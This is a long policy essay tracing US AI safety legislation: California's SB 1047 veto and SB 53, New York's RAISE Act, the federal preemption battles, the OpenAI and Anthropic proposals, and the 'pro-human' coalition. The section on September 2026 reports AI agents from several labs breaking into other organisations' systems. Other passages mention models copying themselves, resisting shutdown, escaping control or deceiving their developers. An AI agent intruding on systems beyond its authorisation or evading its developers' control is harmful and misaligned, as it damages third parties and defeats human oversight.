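In California, outside organisations can sponsor a bill, which means they help write it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and the progressive nonprofit Economic Security California Action. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, says the third sponsor contributed CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster where academics could train models without venture capital. According to the post, a deal combined two sets of proposals into one bill.

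Each sponsor could explain the bill in its own way. Their joint statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), discussed the bill in terms of AI safety. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) presented the bill as a way to hold Big Tech accountable. The socialist magazine *Jacobin* went further and called the dispute "capitalism versus humanity". In all three, AI might do enormous harm, but the emphasis moves from the technology to the company that owns it.

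SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, also supported SB 1047. Its letter to Newsom was mostly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their work, which the bill did not address. Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred of the union's members to the campaign. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, thought these actors simply disliked AI, and said some of them dismissed the catastrophic risk altogether. Astral Codex Ten partly disagrees, because a later open letter from performers did discuss existential risk. Either way, the union could support the bill without sharing the safety researchers' forecasts.

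Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and so did Elon Musk. In a poll that supporters and opponents worded together, Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25. Supporters had considered the wording of an earlier poll by opponents badly biased.

### The case against it

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investors Ron Conway, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, publicly opposed her own party's bill, and other members of Congress wrote to object. Some opponents called the bill a plot by the largest AI companies to burden smaller rivals, even though three of those companies lobbied against it.

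Developers of open models had the most specific complaint, because they cannot recall copies that other people have stripped of safeguards. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would ruin open-source AI. The final text partly addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. A company that retrained a model also took over responsibility for the result if it spent more than $10 million and used enough computing power. But the original developer still had to take reasonable care that cheaper modifications would not enable a critical harm. It is hard to see how anyone releasing a powerful open model could be confident of meeting that duty.

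*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) reports that critics also objected to the bill's timing, because they thought it would attach liability to best practices that did not exist yet. Supporters replied that most large developers had already promised to test their models and plan for safety, and that the bill only made those promises binding. Kohler and Klaus add that AI developers must already take reasonable care under tort law, which lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness. This makes the bill look both less radical and less necessary. Its main addition was to let the state act against a developer that refused to test its models, without waiting for an injured person to sue.

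Opponents also argued that national security was a federal responsibility, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the state could lose its place as the global hub of innovation (CalChamber, 2024). Supporters could point out that Congress had passed no legislation on the issue.

As at the Bletchley summit, critics in California complained that present harms were being overlooked. They said the bill dealt with fantasies while neglecting disinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. Supporters answered that other bills could cover these problems, and the legislature's record supports them. In the month before the veto, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on what he called specific, known risks of AI, so at least in Sacramento, attention to catastrophe had not kept legislators from addressing other harms.

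### What Wiener gave up

Wiener's first draft was much stricter. Under an early version reproduced by LegiPlex, developers would have had to consider, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Few developers could honestly rule that out before the model existed. The draft also covered some models below the computing threshold, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis.

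The state Senate nevertheless passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Over the summer, a state Assembly committee proposed dropping an exemption for supposedly safe models and adding outside audits from 2028. The final bill moved the start of the audits up to 2026.

The largest concessions came on 15 August. Bustamante writes that Wiener took industry advice and removed a proposed new agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the penalty for perjury. Anthropic had asked him in July to abandon the agency and to punish companies for disasters instead of policing their precautions in advance, and it got most of what it wanted. Zvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that, under the final rules, the attorney general could fine a developer for carelessness only if it had caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Otherwise, the attorney general could only ask a court to order changes. The bill's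 text also allowed fines for an imminent threat to public safety.

After these changes, Dario Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. The concessions had won qualified support from one of the large developers, and they may have made it easier for legislators to vote yes. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate then approved the amended version by 30 to 9.

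### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the argument for the bill but objected to its method. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state had no role in national security risks. But he wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting or with sensitive data, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

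Newsom's objection about size has some merit, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. But it cannot have been decisive, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues. His second objection suggests regulating the uses of AI instead of its developers. That suits a hospital or a bank, but a terrorist who adapts a model to make a weapon will not comply with rules about its use.

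Supporters of the bill looked for other motives. Astral Codex Ten suggests that wealthy investors influenced Newsom, especially Conway, who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021. Conway reportedly lobbied against the bill, but the post offers no evidence that this changed Newsom's mind. Newsom noted in his veto message that 32 of the industry's 50 leading companies are in California, and his concern for that industry would be enough to explain the veto.

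### The working group and SB 53

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom announced that experts would help the state develop its own approach, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill's supporters had reason to expect little from the group, because the first expert he named, Fei-Fei Li, had campaigned against the bill, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up.

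Its final report, published in June 2025, was more useful to them. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the report's strong emphasis on transparency and reporting. Wiener's SB 53, a bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, was already before the legislature. In July he amended it to require published safety plans and incident reports, and the finished law credits the group by name.

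Arguments about SB 1047 had centered on how likely a catastrophe was, because liability seemed prudent or absurd depending on one's forecast. Disclosure required less agreement, since legislators who feared loss of control could vote for it as a precaution and those who doubted the danger could vote for it to learn more. Disclosure would also produce some of the evidence that Newsom had said was missing. The group gave both sides a respectable reason to change position, though it was not quite an epistemic community in Haas's sense because Newsom had assembled it after making his decision.

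Few legislators needed to change their position. The Senate approved the final SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same margin as for SB 1047. The important change was Newsom's. Anthropic, whose letter on SB 1047 had been hesitant, endorsed SB 53 outright, and OpenAI and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, made approving statements once SB 53 was law. An analysis by the California Legislature again lists Economic Security California Action and Encode as sponsors, with a newer group, the Secure AI Project, in place of the Center for AI Safety's political arm.

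After the veto, Ball worried that safety advocates would form an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against disinformation to pass something much broader. He urged the safety advocates to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces, and suggested audits, whistleblower protection and transparency. SB 53 contains the last two. The unions' main gain was three of the 14 seats on the body that would plan CalCompute if the state funds it.

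### New York follows California

The RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 kept the central idea of SB 1047, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), Hochul complained of "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity". *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (City & State, 2025) reports that she replaced the bill with the text of SB 53, almost word for word. Hochul thus used California's compromise to weaken a stronger bill in New York.

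Gounardes and Bores negotiated some of it back. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened. Their frameworks must explain how they "handle" risks, while California's law requires them to explain only how they "approach" risks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can consider further reporting rules. From January 2027, large developers must file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the office's costs in order to operate a frontier model in New York.

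But the sponsors lost the ban on unsafe releases and a definition based on computing costs, which would have covered well-funded start-ups with little revenue, as well as some Chinese developers. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed the alignment with California as a step against a patchwork of state rules. But the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the changes still leave New York with its own standard, just as the federal government was trying to displace such laws.

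### Dilution or foundation?

Both laws are weaker than SB 1047. Legislators kept nearly all of the danger it described, including loss of control, but removed most of the duties that would have made developers act on it. The legislature's findings in SB 53 acknowledge that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, but the company decides what goes into it and can later weaken it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

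Under these laws, a company that breaks its own framework or misleads the public about catastrophic risk can now face a penalty, and employees who warn the state now have some protection. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that supporters regarded the law as a first step. Bores made the same argument about his own law, saying New York had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling" on AI safety, although some in the industry had claimed it was.

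In May 2026, Gounardes tried to build on the RAISE Act with a new bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026). It would require an outside verifier to check every year whether each large developer had followed its framework. Verifiers would see unredacted documents and publish a summary, and from 2029 they would need state accreditation. These checks are possible only because the RAISE Act makes companies write down what they intend to do. The bill is the best evidence for the foundation theory, though that evidence is limited because introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

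It is too early to judge the laws by what companies have disclosed. Anyone can read the frameworks and the reports on new models, but incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. California's first anonymised account of incidents is due in January 2027, and New York's is due in 2028. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether companies are reporting incidents fully.

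California has taken early steps toward enforcement since the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) quotes him as "looking very closely" at Anthropic too.

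In November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A claim of deception could draw on SB 53, which forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or on older consumer law. But Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance". Public nuisance is a centuries-old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community, and it does not depend on SB 53. If the claim succeeds, a court could hold an AI developer responsible for dangerous conduct, not just for what it disclosed, without the statute that Newsom vetoed.

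## Federal preemption: how AI companies use safety arguments

Congress could preempt, or override, both state laws, either by passing a valid law that conflicts with them or by barring states from regulating AI at all. Since 2025, the White House and several large AI companies have wanted federal preemption for AI. OpenAI now argues for it partly on safety grounds, although its first request to Congress, in 2023, was for a licensing agency.

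### From a licence to a single standard

Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk, which he had signed. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke a company's licence if it broke safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests of whether a model could do dangerous things, such as copy itself and escape. No American law has gone that far. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified with him, asked instead for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

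By March 2025 OpenAI was asking for nearly the opposite. It urged the Trump administration to shield developers from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with federal testers, and presented this as a way to stay ahead of China. When Altman returned to the Senate that May, he said that requiring government approval for new models would be disastrous for American leadership. Zvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, accused him of a "pivot to jingoism" and of acting as if AI posed no major risks. Zvi is a hostile critic, and the hearing was mainly about competition with China, but Altman plainly no longer supported the licence.

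### What senators heard about risk

Altman's 2023 appearance opened a series of six hearings on AI oversight, which ran into 2024 and took 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) went through all of it and sorted passages of about three lines each by theme to find out which beliefs about AI the industry and the senators shared.

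One belief was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said OpenAI's tools might one day help with climate change and cancer, but admitted that current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Another belief was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally of Nvidia said the genie was out of the bottle. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The last belief, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies build American values into AI and that heavy regulation would help China or imitate it.

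A senator could hold all of these beliefs, fear an AI catastrophe, and still conclude that the government should let companies keep building while it wrote rules about release and use. The hearings did little to weaken the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they made the strongest proposed remedy, stopping development, look unrealistic.

The study is less convincing about where senators got these ideas. Leach argues that industry witnesses supplied them, but Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, before Dally used it at the third. Senator Chris Coons also brought up Chinese values at the first. Industry dominated the witness list less than the paper suggests. The appendix classes eight of the 21 witnesses as simply from the technology industry, and five more as partly or formerly so. The paper also quotes representative examples without counting them,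 so a reader cannot tell how often anyone objected. The Brennan Center does offer some support for the paper's account of the themes. Describing Senate hearings in September 2023, it also found company leaders warning that excessive regulation would stifle innovation, and raising fears about China.

### The moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The clause offered almost nothing in their place. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas later rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money.

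The opposition was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected, mainly because the clause would take away their power to protect their residents. Child-safety groups wanted states to remain free to deal with chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Musicians had just won a law in Tennessee against AI imitations of their voices and did not want to lose it. Populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley saw the clause as a gift to Big Tech. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the package without noticing the clause. She defended states' rights, but she also said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

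That last remark came closest to the safety advocates' own argument. Groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode opposed the moratorium because only the states were then likely to pass binding rules on frontier models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposed it, though he did not oppose preemption in principle. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he wanted a federal disclosure standard and thought states could meanwhile pass narrow disclosure rules, which the federal standard would later supersede.

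Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, decided the outcome. She first agreed with Cruz to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. A day later she concluded that the exemptions were too weak and joined Democrats in moving to delete the clause. The Senate deleted it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium had more support than that margin suggests, because its supporters, including Cruz, voted against it once it was certain to lose.

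Safety advocates were on the winning side, but fear of catastrophe had little to do with the result. Their side won mostly because of people with other concerns. In *Framing AI Regulation in Congress*, Listokin (2026) studied transcripts of the congressional debate and found that Republicans emphasised competitiveness and national security, while Democrats emphasised privacy, equity, child safety and procedure. Catastrophe is not among the main themes in her summary, and members of Congress gave the whole subject little sustained attention.

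### An order in place of a law

Supporters of preemption kept looking for a way to pass it. Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025), a digest of that September's committee sessions, reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute offered a House panel either another general moratorium or a narrower preemption of particular kinds of law, including laws on frontier models. In November, House leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, with Trump's encouragement. State attorneys general and Republican governors objected again, and the leaders gave up in early December.

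Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order works indirectly:

- The Justice Department sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department lists the state laws it considers most burdensome, and can withhold some broadband money from states that have them.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission look for ways to override state laws with powers they already have.
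- White House advisers draft a preemption law for Congress, which must leave states free to protect children.

The exemption for children addressed the concerns of one of the groups that had defeated the moratorium. The order made no such concession to safety advocates. A leaked draft had dismissed SB 53 as a law based on speculation about catastrophic risk. The signed order left out that passage and used Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as its example.

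States and privacy advocates challenged the order's legal basis. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the communications commission's role in the order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, has contested every federal move towards preemption since then.

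The White House published a framework advising Congress on AI on 20 March 2026. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* counts seven priorities in it, beginning with the protection of children. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the White House told Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", but to rely instead on existing agencies and industry-led standards. Anthropic announced Mythos less than three weeks after the framework was published, and by May White House officials were discussing licences.

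### The Great American AI Act

The first serious attempt to trade state laws for federal duties came on 4 June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had wanted stricter oversight, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to take part.

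Under the deal described in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), large developers would publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to regular audits. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would get $100 million a year and the power to write rules for the auditors and revoke their licences. In return, federal law would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

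Bullock, a lawyer who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", thinks the bill is the best federal plan so far but would still vote against it. Some supporters say that its preemption clause would displace only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If that were certain, Bullock thinks, most safety advocates would back the bill or stay neutral, because they would be giving up state rules on catastrophic risk for stronger federal ones. But the clause uses the words "specifically regulating", which appear in no earlier statute, and he expects courts to read them more broadly than those supporters do.

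Organised safety groups took a similar line. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but rejected its preemption, arguing that state laws on child safety and consumer protection did far more for Americans. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI legislation. By then, safety advocates were defending laws on subjects other than AI safety, partly on principle and probably also to keep the goodwill of the groups that had helped them in 2025.

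In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), thinks this could lead to a federal standard without ending the variety of state laws.

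### What OpenAI offers

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order on testing. OpenAI's account of the danger is much closer to the safety field's than Trump's is. It includes loss of control and gives most attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi chose to take an optimistic view but complained that OpenAI was still not candid about the full scope of the problem.

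Developers would have to assess severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, protect their models from theft and report incidents. An outside auditor would check each large developer every year. Much of this would copy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the audit requirement in SB 315, a similar Illinois law. The incident reports would cover "deployed models", so a developer might not have to report a break-in by a model it was still testing.

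The main addition is a compulsory CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once the centre has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The plan includes no power to stop a release, so it relies on disclosure and later liability. Fatima Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this the design's weakest point for catastrophic risks, because neither can undo a catastrophe. She also criticises the deadline, because "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest", and suggests giving a late evaluator a limited extension instead. She worries, too, that Congress can abolish state laws in a day, while CAISI would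 need years to work out how to measure loss of control or self-improvement, and that there might be no working rules in the meantime.

OpenAI's proposal would override every state law that regulates "the same frontier safety risks", but leave states youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to pass matching laws, which would become a national standard in practice and then a model for Congress. Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, calls this plan "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He warns states that go further against "mission creep" and creating a patchwork of rules. He presents uniformity as the choice of anyone who truly puts safety first, and suggests that other approaches are "performative".

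### What Anthropic offers

On 10 June, Anthropic published its own plan, the *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), and asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards*, 2026). The plan covers the four dangers, including loss of control, that Amodei listed when he called for mandatory testing. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the state threshold, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. The spending test would include some rich start-ups with little revenue, a group that New York's legislators had tried and failed to cover.

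Every six months, developers would publish a risk assessment that includes any substantially riskier models they use only internally. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted version, examine the models and publish its disagreements. Anthropic would let a government agency eventually take over this work. To discourage companies from hiring the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

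Anthropic's plan differs most from OpenAI's in that it would give the government some way to block or deter dangerous releases. It describes an agency that could fine a developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. But Anthropic lists these as options, alongside limits such as making the agency go to court first, and says policymakers could start with something lighter. Anthropic has therefore endorsed a power to stop models without committing to a particular version of it. The plan also keeps SB 53's main restriction on what counts as a reportable loss of control, that somebody must have died or been hurt, and has a separate category for models that deceive their developers.

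Anthropic wants Congress to override state law only after passing federal rules at least as strong as the strongest in Anthropic's plan. Even then, the federal rules would replace only state laws that serve the same functions, such as testing for catastrophic risk. Lawsuits under state common law would survive, and obeying the federal rules would not protect a company from them. California could probably continue its public nuisance claim against OpenAI under those terms. OpenAI says it opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability, but doesn't say which claims would survive.

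### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an odd alliance behind laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds and gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers supported them too, because closed shops sent them customers. Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI in June 2023. He cast people who sincerely feared AI as the Baptists, and executives who hoped that regulation would protect them from start-ups as the bootleggers. Economists call this broader danger regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules it wants and regulators end up serving it.

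Altman's licensing proposal fitted Andreessen's story well, since an established company can afford a licensing process that might ruin a small one. The 2026 plans fit it less well because they exempt small developers, although Khan calls OpenAI's audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. Both companies would also be asking competitors to do things they already do themselves. Anthropic, for example, was already publishing much of the information it wanted others to disclose before any law required it to.

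A company can also profit from a weak federal rule that prevents stricter state ones, and the case against OpenAI is stronger here. It fought SB 1047, sought relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation, and approved of SB 53 only after it became law. It now wants Congress to adopt similar rules and bar states from adding to them. Lehane's warning that a patchwork of state laws would burden start-ups is a weak defense, because most of SB 53's duties fall only on large companies, and Lehane says that the three states' laws are aligned.

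The companies can reasonably reply that Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent the fear to protect a product. A national standard also has merits regardless of who proposes it, because companies sell the same model in every state and no state has the federal government's classified information about weapons. Bullock, who does not sell a model, makes a similar case. He notes that xAI satisfies California's law with a bare description of its safety practices, and that Illinois lets developers pay their own auditors without giving any agency clear power to write rules for them.

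Companies' motives for seeking preemption may matter less than its terms. American carmakers accepted federal emissions standards in the 1960s partly to avoid a different rule in every state. In 1967 Congress preempted state standards but let California keep setting stricter ones, and in 1970 it sharply tightened the federal standards.

To judge what AI companies believe, legislators could look at which offers the companies refuse. Sincere and cynical companies would both accept strong federal duties in exchange for preemption, so accepting that offer wouldn't show which kind a company is. Only a cynical company should welcome preemption with weak duties or none. The moratorium was close to such an offer, and Anthropic publicly opposed it while OpenAI was seeking relief from state laws. As a smaller test, legislators could replace OpenAI's automatic permission with the extension Khan suggests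 and see whether the company's lobbyists object. Records of what companies request in private would be better evidence than either test, and lawsuits such as California's may eventually produce some.

Changes of position are harder to interpret. OpenAI returned to supporting mandatory duties in June 2026, after the mood in the White House changed, but also after Mythos gave everyone new evidence of danger. Its earlier retreat from licensing looks worse, because the administration had changed between 2023 and 2025, while models had become more capable and nobody had shown that they were safer. Campaign money is another clue, since OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing political groups before the 2026 midterms.

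## The "pro-human" alliance and the 2026 midterm elections

The people who defeated the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 had united against one clause in one bill. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development, tried to build a lasting movement, which it called "pro-human", from much the same mix of unions, child-safety campaigners, conservatives and progressives. By September 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, was sharing its stage with Steve Bannon. AI companies and their critics were by then spending tens of millions of dollars on the coming midterm elections.

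### From one sentence to 33 principles

FLI released its first text for this alliance, a single sentence, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories wanted governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public clearly supported it. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and several evangelical leaders. More than 50,000 people had signed by November, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

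Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, this one named a remedy, but its supporters interpreted it in different ways. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary, which suggests that no safety measure would satisfy him. According to Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel over small differences.

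FLI published a poll alongside the statement. It found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and that 5 per cent supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark of FLI used the second figure to claim that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll did not include that question.

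In March 2026 FLI and its allies published a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes how they drafted it in a series of workshops and ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans. The first supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns for marriage and family life. By early December just over 900 people and 313 organisations had signed it.

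The table compares the Declaration with the 2025 text, including the short preamble that introduced it on the website of the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

| Concern | Statement, October 2025 | Declaration, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Last in the preamble's list of concerns | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Ban on superintelligence until the two conditions hold | Similar ban; off-switches; no systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown |
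| Work and economic power | "Economic obsolescence" | Shared prosperity; no monopolies; no bailouts |
| Liberty and dignity | Loss of both | Data rights; free speech and religion; no legal personhood for AI |
| Children, family and faith | Not mentioned | No emotional exploitation of children; no replacement of family, friends or faith communities |
| Company liability | Not mentioned | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives |
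| Misuse for hacking or weapons | "National security risks" | National security in the preamble, but no principle on hacking or on weapons made with AI's help |

The Declaration's preamble warns of a "race to replace" people, first as carers, creators and companions, and then in most jobs. Parents, teachers and factory workers can each find one of their own concerns in that warning. The Declaration leaves out extinction but keeps loss of control, and its demands on that risk are stricter than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

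The drafters loosened one condition of the ban. The 2025 version required scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be" done safely, while the 2026 version requires them to agree only that it "can be". A scientist who expects companies to be careless could still agree that it can be done safely.

They also gave testing before release a new purpose. Safety researchers wanted these tests to find out whether a model could help make a weapon or escape its developer's control. The Declaration's testing clause is about chatbots that might encourage suicide or worsen a mental illness. A model could pass every one of those tests and still be extremely dangerous in other ways.

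The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, did not fully accept even this version. In a supplement to the Declaration, its technology institute supported the "spirit" of the principles but added others on collective bargaining, copyright and retraining. It also warned against conceding that AI's adoption is inevitable. The supplement stressed the technology's limitations, and people who think AI can't replace a skilled worker have little reason to fear that it will soon outperform everyone.

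Sabatier's framework suggests that when a coalition adopts an argument from outside, it changes the argument more than it changes itself. In this case FLI, which supplied the argument, changed too. It had worked on extreme risks for a decade, but in early 2026 it started an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million, and agreed to help Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, collect reports of harm from AI companions.

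A superintelligence ban was popular enough that FLI had little need to hide it among other causes. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters published with the Declaration, 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, nearly as many as the 73 per cent who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. The figures show that people support these policies when a campaign asks them, but they don't show how much people would give up for them.

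### The alarm of September 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face that summer was not the first. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service, two months earlier (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*). By mid-October, agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on other organisations' systems (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Safety researchers could now cite actual damage.

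Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who later left Anthropic over safety fears, said that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of AI causing human extinction at more than 10 per cent. Anthropic said it had stopped several scientists whose research could have led to biological weapons. Then, on the weekend of 12 September, Sam Altman postponed OpenAI's stock market listing because of "everything happening with safety", and Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down.

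Trump refused, though he was willing to consider "guardrails". He said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. The public was more worried. In five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix compares, between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though the wording varied a good deal. Democrats were more worried than Republicans.

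### Sanders and Bannon

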